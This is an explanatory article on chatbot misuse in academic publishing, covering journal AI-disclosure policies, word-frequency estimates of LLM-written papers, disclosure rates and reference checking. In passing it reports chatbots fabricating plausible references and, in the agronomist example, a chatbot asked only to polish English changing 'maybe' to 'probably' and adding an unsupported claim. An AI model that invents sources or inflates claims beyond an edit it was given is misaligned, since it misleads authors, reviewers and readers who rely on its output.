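# Chatbot misuse in academic publishing and how it is detected

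## What the rules forbid and how chatbots are used to break them

Chatbot misuse in academic publishing is the use of chatbots by authors or peer reviewers in ways that a journal, conference or preprint server forbids, or without the disclosure it requires. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Most publishers let authors use chatbots for some purposes, so whether a given use counts as misuse depends on the wording of the rule. Anyone who enforces a rule, or judges whether it was enforced fairly, has to establish what the rule means before looking at a manuscript.

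### From manuscript to publication

Authors submit a manuscript through a journal's website, usually with a cover letter and declarations about funding, conflicts of interest and, increasingly, AI use. An editor reads it and may reject it immediately, which publishers call desk rejection. Otherwise the editor sends it to reviewers, typically two or three researchers in the same field. They work unpaid and in confidence, and write reports recommending acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor decides, the authors often revise, and the publisher's staff then copy-edit and typeset the paper. Large computer science conferences also review and publish papers, but on a fixed timetable and with programme chairs instead of editors. Preprint servers such as arXiv post manuscripts without peer review, after a lighter check by moderators.

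Each of these bodies enforces its own rules. Many journals borrow the wording of their rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations medical journals widely follow. Neither committee polices individual papers. An editor can reject a manuscript or retract a published article, but has no power to search an author's computer, and usually refers suspected misconduct to the author's university.

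When an author asks a chatbot to draft a passage, it starts from whatever the author supplies, which may be data, notes or only a title, and repeatedly adds a likely continuation of the text so far. The result is fully generated text, which an LLM wrote from a prompt with little or no human draft. When the author asks it to edit, the result is AI-polished text, which a person wrote and an LLM then edited for grammar, flow or clarity. Unlike a spell-checker, a chatbot rewrites the whole passage, and it can turn a cautious statement into a firm one. When asked for a citation, a chatbot that does not search a database produces names, a title, a journal and a year that suit the topic. If no such publication exists, this is a fabricated reference. Chatbots that search the web are less likely to invent papers, but they can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

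### The main kinds of rule

The most widely shared rule among publishers is that a chatbot cannot be an author. COPE (2023) took that position in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, arguing that a tool cannot take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. In October 2026 Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, read 49 publisher and society policies for its tracker, *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026). It found that 45 rule out AI authorship, four do not address it and none allows it.

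Bans on AI text have not lasted as well. The *Science* family of journals dropped its ban in November 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, the publisher called its earlier stance "very restrictive". It now let authors use AI as a writing aid if they noted this in the cover letter and acknowledgements and gave details, including the full prompt, in the methods section. Narrower restrictions persist, such as those the machine-learning conference NeurIPS places on position papers.

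Disclosure requirements have replaced the ban. Of the 49 policies Manusights counted, 44 require authors to disclose AI use, three cover only AI use in the research itself, and one has no requirement. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reported that an earlier survey of about 5,000 journals, by Yi Bu of Peking University and colleagues, found that 70% had an AI policy, though authors hardly ever make the disclosures. Manusights looked mainly at large publishers and leading journals, which probably explains much of the gap between the two figures.

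Disclosure rules vary considerably. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should describe their use in both the cover letter and the work itself, and an editor may in some circumstances treat failure to disclose as misconduct. Under *Generative AI policies for journals*, Elsevier requires a separate declaration that names the tool, gives the reason for using it and states that the authors accept full responsibility. Elsevier prints this declaration with the article. By Manusights' count, the statement most often goes in the methods section (31 policies) or the acknowledgements (20), and some publishers accept more than one place. An author who moves a rejected paper to another publisher and leaves the statement where it was can therefore break the new publisher's rule without hiding anything.

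The oldest and simplest rule behind all of these is that authors are responsible for what they submit. COPE applies it even to the parts an AI tool produced. In principle, a journal could rely on this rule alone and have none about AI tools.

On 10 September 2026 Springer Nature announced, in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, a framework that focuses more on how authors, reviewers and editors use AI than on whether they do. A table in its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* sorts uses by risk into green, amber and red. Green uses help with expression without affecting scientific judgement, such as having an LLM polish the language. Amber uses may shape interpretation, such as suggesting analytical or experimental approaches or drafting explanatory summaries, and they need human oversight and disclosure. Springer Nature forbids red uses, which include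 fabricating data or citations, generating core research reasoning without disclosure and handing a peer review over to an LLM.

Reviewers must also keep unpublished manuscripts confidential. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* bars reviewers, editors and publishers from uploading a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. Manusights found 29 policies that forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI tools and seven more that allow it only under conditions. Springer Nature's earlier *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools, but since a change in 2026 they may make limited use of secure or institutionally approved ones. Elsevier lets reviewers improve the language of a report with a private tool, meaning one that neither keeps what they type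 nor learns from it, and asks them to disclose its use. According to Manusights, Cambridge bars reviewers from sharing manuscript content with any AI tool unless the journal agrees, and treats a breach as peer-review misconduct, while eLife lets reviewers use generative AI if they disclose it. The machine-learning conference ICML ran two reviewing policies side by side.

Editors and reviewers may breach confidentiality by pasting a suspicious paper into an AI detector, a program that estimates from the words alone whether an LLM produced a text. Springer Nature warns that some institutional versions of these detectors retain what users upload and train on it, which makes them unfit for unpublished manuscripts.

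### Where copy-editing ends

Most disputes about disclosure concern the use of a chatbot to improve prose that a person has already written. An older Springer Nature page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defined "AI assisted copy editing" as improvements to human-generated text for readability and style, including changes of wording, but excluding "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation". Authors did not have to declare such copy editing. This exemption was still in the guidance earlier in 2026, but the current guidance says authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing. Undeclared copy editing that followed the rule in the spring would not follow it in December, so to judge a case fairly, an editor needs the wording that applied on the day of submission.

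Springer Nature's new wording is also unclear about when authors must disclose AI copy editing. In the coloured table, polishing is green, and the publisher describes disclosure of green uses as something that enhances trust, which sounds optional. "Extensive copy editing or writing support" is amber, and authors must disclose it. But in the questions and answers further down, the publisher tells authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, without distinguishing light from extensive editing. Manusights, reading the same three tiers on the Nature journals' page, recorded disclosure of green uses as encouraged. An author could reasonably read them the same way, and the guidance does not define when copy editing becomes extensive.

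Elsevier does not require authors to declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but they must declare "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), the company's explanation of the policy, adds changes of content to that list. Neither version quite covers using a chatbot to replace half the vocabulary while leaving every sentence in its place. Elsevier also exempts AI features in specialist disability-related software, if the author uses them solely for accessibility.

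The STM Association, the trade body for scholarly publishers, tried to supply common terms in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), which has nine classes of activity. One is refining the language of text that humans mainly wrote, for which STM's 2023 guidelines recommended no disclosure. Another is writing or drafting, which includes using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text". Translation has its own class. The classification usefully makes clear that a thorough rewrite counts as drafting even when a person wrote the first version, but the boundary still depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. STM left publishers to decide what to permit and what must be declared.

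Publishers differ on whether authors must disclose using AI to polish their language. Manusights lists PLOS, IEEE and IOP Publishing as exempting language polishing or routine editing, and the American Chemical Society as wanting all AI use disclosed. That list may be out of date, since *PLOS Medicine* published an editorial on updates to PLOS's AI policies, Routledge's *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), on 2 December 2026. For medical journals, ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes spell-checking and grammar correction as generally acceptable and says content generation should be weighed "in the context of the work", but it still expects authors to disclose if and how they used an LLM.

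*Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) announced new guidelines from Oxford University Press after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unsure when they should disclose AI use. Of the more than 2,600 people surveyed, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work, and only 36% kept any record of their AI use, according to *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (Research Information, 2026). The guidelines expect authors to disclose any "significant" use, the same adjective mentioned earlier.

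Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, takes a harder line. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn told Bradford that authors who don't disclose chatbot use aren't merely being cautious: "I would describe it as a lie." Glynn also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because it has no clear boundaries. But those unclear boundaries weaken the accusation of lying, because some authors who don't disclose believe they are exempt, and an editor cannot tell them from the liars by reading the paper. The accusation fits much better where an author let a chatbot write whole sections, or denied using one when the journal asked.

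### Forms of misuse

The clearest violation is undisclosed drafting, in which an author gives a chatbot some results and an outline, pastes the output into the manuscript, and either ticks the box for no AI use or leaves out the declaration. The offence is the concealment, and because the science may be sound, reviewers may find no error. ICMJE tells editors to ask authors directly and to bear in mind that authors may not admit it. *From Detection to Disclosure* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) covers a COPE forum that discussed what to do next. There was no uniform guidance on suspected but undisclosed use, and the recommendation was to handle it like other integrity concerns where proof is lacking. COPE's retraction guidelines of August 2025 list undisclosed involvement of AI among the grounds for retracting a published paper, according to the editing company Enago.

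Authors who declare their use of AI can still break the rules by failing to check their references. Elsevier permits authors to find sources with AI, asks them to declare it, and warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection. STM likewise recognises using an AI tool to look for related articles, but not using one to generate plausible references to papers that do not exist. Manusights describes a composite of several cases handled by integrity committees, in which a biomedical team let ChatGPT suggest citations for an introduction and 12 of the 43 references turned out not to exist. The numbers are only illustrative, but it is typical of such cases that nobody set out to deceive and nobody looked the papers up.

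A reviewer short of time can upload the manuscript to a chatbot, ask for a report and paste the answer into the journal's form. This breaks two rules. The upload may breach confidentiality, and the pasted report delegates a judgement that the editor asked a particular expert to make. A secure tool solves only the confidentiality problem. A reviewer who writes an honest report and has a chatbot tidy the English has not delegated that judgement but may still need to disclose the chatbot's use. The Scholarly Kitchen's advice on a polished review was "Disclose it."

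Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship. A mill produces a manuscript, often with invented or recycled data, sells places on the author list to researchers who need publications for a degree or a promotion, and submits the paper, sometimes suggesting reviewers it controls. Mills existed long before ChatGPT, but because writing is slow, they reused templates and copied passages, and editors could catch them with software that compares a submission with published text. Chatbots largely remove the need to reuse text, because they can write each manuscript from scratch in fluent English. They can also supply the tables. Presenting machine-made results as original data is the ninth class in STM's list, and the one that STM's 2023 guidelines recommended prohibiting outright.

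Disclosure rules do little to stop paper mills, because a customer who will put their name to an invented experiment will not hesitate to make a false AI declaration. Mill papers also break older rules on authorship and data, which an editor can enforce without proving that a chatbot was used. The resemblance in prose can cause trouble for honest authors, since a real study by someone writing in a second language can have the same smooth chatbot English as a mill's invented one.

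### One paragraph under four rules

Suppose an agronomist whose first language is not English writes the following, about cover crops, which farmers grow to protect the soil between harvests:

> We measured soil moisture in 14 plots during two summers. In the plots with cover crop the moisture was higher in July, but in August we see no difference. Maybe this is because August was very rainy in both years.

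The agronomist asks a chatbot to improve the English and gets this (both versions are invented for illustration):

> We measured soil moisture in 14 plots over two summers. Plots with cover crops retained more moisture in July, but we found no difference in August. Heavy rainfall in both Augusts probably masked the water-saving effect of the cover crops.

The first sentence of the rewrite has one new preposition. The second has a new structure, and "retained" suggests a mechanism where the draft reported only a measurement. The third changes the meaning. "Maybe" has become "probably", and the sentence now treats the cover crops' water-saving effect as established but hidden by the rain. The human draft, despite its clumsy English, passes all four rules. The rewrite's results under each rule are below.

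| Rule | Rewrite, not declared | Rewrite, declared |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI text | Breach | Breach |
| Polishing only, with disclosure | Breach | First two sentences pass; the third probably does not |
| Disclosure | Breach at Elsevier; arguably none where the publisher exempts polishing | Passes |
| Responsibility for content only | Passes if the authors can defend the third sentence | The same |

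A ban on all chatbot use is the quickest rule to apply and the harshest, because it treats a language edit the same as an invented study. It also does the most harm to people who write in a second language.

Some publishers still allow AI only for polishing. Elsevier, for example, lets its book authors use AI "only to improve the language and readability of their work", with disclosure (*The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the review process*). Our agronomist asked the chatbot only to polish the paragraph, but it also added a claim. Restoring "maybe" and deleting the water-saving effect would bring the paragraph within the rule. But an editor who sees only the finished version can't tell that the chatbot added the effect, so the rule is nearly unenforceable unless the author has kept the draft. Elsevier advises journal authors to keep prompts, outputs and tracked changes,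 and expects them to provide documentation on request.

Under Elsevier's disclosure rule for journals, the restructured second sentence is probably enough to require a declaration. Once the authors declare the tool, the paragraph complies with that rule despite its inflated claim, because disclosure only informs readers about the tool and leaves the truth of the sentence to the authors and reviewers. The responsibility rule makes the authors answerable for that truth. If they cannot show that cover crops save water in these plots, the sentence is a fault, and the agronomist would be equally responsible for it after typing it by hand.

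### Three rates

Whichever rule a journal chooses, its checks will miss some breaches and accuse some people wrongly, and three quantities describe how often.

The false-positive rate is the share of rule-abiding texts that a check wrongly flags. If a journal checks 1,000 manuscripts that follow its rule and flags 10 of them, the rate is 1%.

Recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that a check flags. A check that flags 60 of 100 manuscripts with undeclared AI drafting has a recall of 60%.

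The base rate is the share of all examined texts that actually break the rule. It depends on the rule's wording as well as on authors' conduct, so a publisher that withdraws its exemption for copy-editing, as Springer Nature did, can raise its base rate even if no author changes habits.

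## Estimating how much published writing is machine-written

A journal can measure a check's false-positive rate and recall by testing it on papers whose history it knows, but it can't measure the base rate that way, because nobody has a list of the papers that broke the rule. Researchers can estimate something close to the base rate, the share of a large body of text that LLMs wrote or edited, by counting words across thousands or millions of papers. This corpus-level estimate describes the whole collection and doesn't identify which texts are LLM-written. Published estimates range from 2%, for papers from 2023, to 89%, for papers from December 2025. Most of the spread comes from the date of the papers, the formula, and what each study counts as use.

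### Excess vocabulary

LLMs overuse certain words, and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 those words became much more common in scientific papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) uses this increase to estimate LLM use, adapting the idea of excess mortality from epidemiology. Excess mortality in a pandemic is the number of deaths above what earlier years predict, and it can be calculated without knowing what each person died of.

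Kobak and colleagues analyzed 15.1 million English-language abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts in which it appeared at least once. They drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024, skipping 2023 because LLMs might already have affected it. The frequency gap is the observed 2024 share minus the predicted share. For "potential", the gap was 5.2 percentage points, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts that year had been processed with an LLM.

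The fastest-growing words are not the most informative. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected in 2024, and *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) put the growth of "delve" across six databases at 1,500%. But the word was so rare before that even a very large relative increase affects few abstracts.

Vocabulary changes for other reasons too, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for every year from 2013. Before the COVID pandemic, no word's gap exceeded one percentage point. In 2021 they counted 190 excess words, almost all subject-specific, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 they counted 454, of which 379 were style words that would fit a paper on any topic, mostly verbs and adjectives. The pandemic explains the excess nouns in 2021, but a new disease would not explain why authors in every branch of medicine suddenly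 began using words like "showcasing" more often.

To detect more LLM text, the researchers pooled the style words, or markers, and counted abstracts that contained at least one. A pool of 291 rare markers gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate pool of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

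This estimate is only a minimum. Suppose the earlier trend predicts that 20% of abstracts will contain a marker, but 50% do. Out of 1,000 abstracts, that is 500 instead of the expected 200. If only LLMs changed the vocabulary, they were used on at least the extra 300, or 30% of the total. The count misses LLM-edited abstracts that contain no marker, and those that would have contained one anyway, since they are among the expected 200.

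### The mixture method

The other approach treats the corpus as a blend, in which a share α (alpha) of the text comes from LLMs and the remaining 1 − α from people, and looks for the α that best fits the observed words. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied it to 1.1 million papers from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv and 15 Nature journals. It has four steps:

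1. Take papers from before ChatGPT and record how often each word turns up in a sentence.
2. Produce LLM versions of such papers and record the same frequencies for them. Liang and colleagues had an LLM reduce each human paragraph to an outline and then write a full paragraph from the outline. Asking for a paper from its title alone would have yielded invented results and unrealistic prose.
3. For each sentence in the corpus under study, calculate how probable its words are under the human frequencies (P) and under the LLM frequencies (Q). Each is a product over the vocabulary, with a factor for every word that is present and for every word that is absent.
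4. Choose the α between 0 and 1 that makes the whole corpus most probable, which means the largest sum of log((1 − α)P + αQ) over all sentences.

With a single group of markers, this reduces to one equation:

observed share = (1 − α) × human share + α × LLM share

In the example, 50% of the 1,000 abstracts contain a marker, compared with 20% of human-written abstracts. Suppose 80% of LLM-written abstracts contain one. If α is the share of abstracts written by LLMs, then 0.5 = 0.2(1 − α) + 0.8α, so α is 50%. The estimate of about 50% is consistent with the lower bound of 30% from the same abstracts.

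The more precise estimate depends heavily on that 80%. If only 65% of LLM abstracts contained markers, α would be 67%, and if 95% did, it would be 40%. To generate the LLM sample, researchers have to guess which models authors used and what they asked for. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) points to two mixture studies that both examined computer science abstracts posted to arXiv in early 2024. One estimated 35% and the other 18%.

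Liang and colleagues tested their own version on mixtures they made with known LLM shares between 0% and 25%, and it was never off by more than 3.5 percentage points. For November 2022, when the true figure should have been close to zero, it estimated between 2.4% and 3.4% for the collections they report, which is a useful measure of its false alarms. They also found that it tends to overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones.

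Their α estimates the share of sentences, not of papers. It is fairly insensitive to light editing. When they had an LLM proofread abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point, so α mostly measures text that an LLM drafted or substantially rewrote.

### How the estimates rose

The results for 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Kobak and colleagues' overall minimum was 13.5%, but the figure varied widely, from about 5% for the UK and Australia to about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. Liang and colleagues estimated that by September 2024 LLMs had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts on arXiv, compared with 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the Nature journals.

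Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 estimate, then analyzed the full texts of 1.2 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical articles. They used the same 379 markers and fitted the trend to data from 2018 to 2022.

They also tightened the formula by dividing the gap by the share of texts in which people would not have used a marker. In the round-number example, the gap is 30 points and 80% of human abstracts contain no marker, so the minimum rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. This is the mixture equation with the share of LLM texts that contain a marker set to 100%, its highest possible value. It gives the smallest α consistent with the data and needs no LLM-generated sample.

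The assumption that 100% of LLM-edited texts contain a marker is far from true for one word, but nearly true for a pool of several hundred words, any of which counts as a marker. If the pool is too large, the method fails because almost every human text also contains a marker. Holzwarth and colleagues tried pools of different sizes, discarded those with large standard errors, and kept the one that gave the highest minimum. They treat this minimum as an actual estimate.

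| Share of papers with signs of LLM use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Anywhere in the main text | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The last row counts a paper if LLM-style vocabulary appears anywhere in its introduction, methods, results or discussion. One paragraph that an author passed through a chatbot could be enough. So 89% is not the share of biomedical prose that LLMs wrote, and it is even further from the share of papers that LLMs wrote. To compare sections of different lengths, Holzwarth and colleagues also took random 255-word passages. In December 2025 they found signs of LLM use in 68% of passages from discussions and 32% of passages from methods sections. The sample leaves out papers in other languages and papers without the four standard sections, so it may not represent fields with different writing conventions.

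The estimate depends mainly on a prediction of how people would have written without LLMs, and by late 2025 that prediction extended three years beyond the data. Researchers who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, which would raise the estimate. Others deliberately avoid the words chatbots are known for, which lowers it. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated documents and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation kept human vocabulary constant, so it checked the arithmetic and not the prediction.

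The estimate depends on how many marker words human writers have picked up. For comparisons between countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed pool of 251 markers. At least one appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which gave an estimate of 68% for 2025. That implies that about 84% of human-written papers would contain a marker. If human writers had picked up enough of the words to raise that share to 90%, the same formula would give (95 − 90)/(100 − 90), or 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues think such borrowing is smaller and slower than the direct effect of LLM editing, which seems plausible, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from word counts alone.

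Other evidence makes a very high figure believable. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used LLMs for help with writing. Siler's study of published articles, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2026, compared how densely papers use markers before and after 2022, and gave estimates of 12% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 57% for 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues consider those figures too low, because Siler's method works as if human and LLM writing never used markers at the same rate, but all the series rise steeply.

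### How many authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared these trends with the AI use that authors admit. In January 2025, 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had an AI policy, with 3,556 requiring disclosure, 27 prohibiting AI use and two allowing it without disclosure. The other 1,529 did not mention AI use. He and Bu then applied the mixture method to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from these journals.

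The AI share rose at about the same rate in journals with a policy and in journals without one. He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed to restrain AI use, but almost all of the policies only required authors to disclose it, so there was little reason to expect authors to use chatbots less. He and Bu also acknowledge that they did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, which weakens the comparison because some papers in the "with policy" group probably predate the rule.

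Counting disclosures is a fairer way to test a disclosure rule. He and Bu searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76, about 0.1%, that disclosed using AI for writing. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that figure and another from the same study, that only one in 40 papers suspected of AI use (2.5%) disclosed it. The two percentages differ because they have different denominators and cover different periods.

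The 0.1% is the share of all papers since the start of 2023 that disclosed AI use, and that total includes the many papers whose authors did not use a chatbot. The one-in-40 ratio covers only the first quarter of 2025, when the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43%. He and Bu divided their estimate of AI content for that quarter by the disclosure rate and got roughly 40, which implies an estimate of about 17%. For every 10,000 papers that quarter, about 43 disclosed AI use, while the estimated AI content was equivalent to about 1,700 papers.

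"Suspected papers" is therefore misleading, because nobody had listed suspects and checked each for a statement. The ratio also depends on how use is defined. A measure like Holzwarth and colleagues', which counts any passage in a paper, would give a much larger numerator, and at 50% the ratio would be well over 100 to one.

The count of 76 probably misses some authors who disclosed using an LLM. He and Bu looked for statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they would have missed declarations made in a cover letter or on a submission form. Their sample was also limited to papers whose full text they could download, which favours open-access publishers. Neither problem could plausibly account for a gap of this size. Disclosure was also rare in a small manual check by Liang and colleagues, who read 200 computer science papers posted to arXiv in February 2024 and found two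 that disclosed using an LLM for writing.

Two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had one, so we would expect roughly this proportion if the policies had no effect on disclosure, though 76 papers are too few to be confident. He and Bu take the rise in disclosure from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later as a sign that the rules may be persuading some authors. In an interview with Bradford, Bu said that researchers were "voting with their keyboards".

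### What one journal saw in its submissions

All these figures describe papers that appeared in print or on a preprint server, but most manuscripts that editors handle never appear in either place. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by the management journal *Organization Science* of its own files, which contained 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026.

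Researchers ran the abstract of each submission to a journal through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). They sorted the submissions into four bands by score, treating anything below 15% as essentially human. As a control, they included submissions from the two years before ChatGPT, nearly all of which the detector classified as human. By February 2026, most new submissions scored above 15%. AI text also increased in the journal's reviews, though more slowly, with over 30% containing some.

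Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023, a baseline that already includes ChatGPT's first year. The number of essentially human submissions fell, so submissions in the AI bands grew by more than the total increase.

Editors judged the submissions with a lot of AI text more harshly. These are the outcomes for manuscripts that arrived after ChatGPT's release:

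| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Submissions with moderate scores did as well as the essentially human ones, since the difference between 11.9% and 13.1% is not statistically significant. Only submissions scoring above 30% did worse.

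This doesn't show that AI text caused the rejections. Weak or hurried authors may rely on chatbots more, an explanation Gartenberg and colleagues also consider. When they compared submissions by the same author, the link between AI score and editorial decisions was no longer significant. They suppose that editors rejected these papers for their quality, probably without recognising the prose as AI-generated, but they did not ask the editors, and some may well have recognised it.

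The decline in writing quality also needs careful interpretation. Gartenberg and colleagues relied mainly on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence and word length. The average abstract's score fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026, and abstracts with higher AI scores tended to be harder to read. AI text also used more jargon, but it was more specific and had fewer passives and less hedging. Gartenberg and colleagues count less hedging as an improvement, but the chatbot made the agronomist's paragraph worse by changing "maybe" to "probably".

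To test whether pressure to publish was behind the surge, they looked at business schools that had begun publishing more in a set of ranked journals after a well-known ranking appeared in 2005. They paired 48 of these schools with 48 that had published at similar rates before the ranking but had not responded to it. After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools increased their submissions more, and the extra papers fell in the AI bands. The overall effect weakened when they excluded mainland China and Hong Kong, and they call their measure of incentives noisy.

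The division into bands and the links to quality and rejection all depend on one detector, Pangram, while the 42% and the readability trend come from the journal's records and the text itself. If Pangram systematically mistook a certain kind of prose for AI text, and editors also disliked that kind of prose, the table would show a link that had nothing to do with chatbots. The control period makes this less likely for purely human writing, but it contained no text that authors had written and then polished with a chatbot. Gartenberg and colleagues say they used AI considerably on their own article, including for outlining and phrasing, and it scored 8.8%. So the essentially human band, which covers scores below 15%, includes writers who used a chatbot and then revised heavily.

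For this reason, they looked only at aggregate trends. They also found that an abstract's score was a reasonable stand-in for the full manuscript's on average, but could be badly off for a particular paper. The vast majority of papers the journal eventually published scored below 15%. A study of published articles in this field would therefore have found little AI text, even though the editors were dealing with a lot of it in submissions.

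### Counting papers instead of words

Researchers can avoid detectors and marker words by ignoring the text. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, used only arXiv's monthly submission counts and the information attached to each paper. Submissions had grown by about 9% a year for decades. Contaldi fitted that trend, allowed for seasons and the pandemic, and searched for the months in which the growth rate changed, without assuming that any AI release mattered.

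The search found two changes since the pandemic. The earlier one, in mid-2022, preceded ChatGPT and came from the expansion of AI research. Outside computer science, submissions kept growing by about 8% a year until late 2025. LLMs therefore had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields during the period when text-based methods show them spreading rapidly through scientific prose.

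The later change came between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after the release of models that can carry out long tasks, including analysis and drafting, with little supervision. From December to September, submissions outside computer science were 17% above trend. arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and in October it began limiting how many papers each person may submit.

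Mathematics changed most, with submissions rising from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, excluding those also listed under computer science. About two thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and much less came from prolific individuals. The share of papers with a single author rose from 29% to 37%. In Liang and colleagues' estimates for 2024, mathematics had the least LLM text of any field. Contaldi suggests that the recent growth is largest in fields where people can do all the research at a desk. Consistent with this, growth in theoretical particle physics sped up in 2026, while growth in experimental particle physics slowed.

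Contaldi's use of calendar dates avoids a bias that affected an earlier study of productivity. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, linked LLM use to higher output across three preprint repositories. They dated each author's adoption from the first month in which a detection method flagged one of that author's abstracts. Critics replied that someone who posts five papers in a month has five chances of being flagged, so the supposed start of LLM use tends to fall in a busy month even when LLMs have no effect on output.

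However, submission counts can't show which papers involved AI or whether they are any good. The argument that AI is the cause relies on timing and the pattern across fields, and Contaldi concedes that an unrelated change in the formal sciences in early 2026 would look the same.

### From an estimate to a case

None of these methods can show whether a particular paper is machine-written. Suppose the true α for the 1,000 abstracts is 50% and LLM text contains markers 80% of the time. Then 400 of the 500 LLM abstracts contain a marker, and so do 100 of the 500 human ones. An editor who rejected every abstract with a marker would reject 100 human abstracts and let through 100 LLM ones. The estimate of 50% would still be right, because it depends only on the totals. Kobak and colleagues say their analysis "cannot identify individual abstracts".

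National figures are especially easy to misuse. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of 2025 papers from South Korea showed signs of LLM use, against 28% of those from the UK. A Korean address is not grounds for suspicion, because authors who write in a second language have the most reason to use a chatbot for purposes that journals allow. The gap in actual use may also be smaller than these figures suggest. Kobak and colleagues note that native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at spotting and deleting the tell-tale words.

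Even a perfect estimate of chatbot use would not measure violations, because journals have different rules. A paper counted in the 89% may have had its English polished at a journal that exempts polishing, or may fully declare its chatbot use. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft, and the acknowledgements name the model and describe what it did. Any good method should count that paper as machine-written, even though it complies with an ordinary disclosure rule.

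An editor cannot use a prevalence figure as the base rate of misuse. If a journal requires authors to declare every use of an LLM, the base rate is the share of papers that used one minus the share that declared it, and He and Bu's figures suggest that too few papers declare it for the subtraction to matter much. If a journal exempts polishing, the base rate is lower by an unknown amount, because He and Bu's method, as they acknowledge, cannot distinguish polishing from generation. The mixture method is not very sensitive to light proofreading, but this helps only a little, since a thorough polish can change as many words as a redraft.

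Holzwarth and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers in which 28% said they had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. These are shares of researchers rather than papers, and people may underreport their use. But they suggest that the base rate could be several times lower for journals that forbid only undeclared drafting than for journals that require every AI edit to be declared.

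## Checking whether the references exist

Looking up the references can sometimes settle an individual case, which counting words can't do. Each reference names a particular work that an editor can search for. A fabricated reference breaks the rule that authors are responsible for what they submit, whatever the journal's policy on chatbots, so the editor doesn't need to prove that an LLM wrote the text. But honest reference lists contain many mistakes and the databases have gaps, so a careless check can lead to a false accusation.

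### How chatbots invent references

A chatbot that doesn't search a database writes references the way it writes prose. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces invented citations to LLMs' training, which favours fluent, plausible text over accuracy. Later training on human feedback can make the problem worse by penalising "I don't know" and rewarding confident answers. References are also easy to imitate because their format is rigid. If a famous paper's details appeared thousands of times in the training text, the model usually gets them right. For a little-cited paper, it relies mainly on which surnames, title words and journals tend to occur together in that field.

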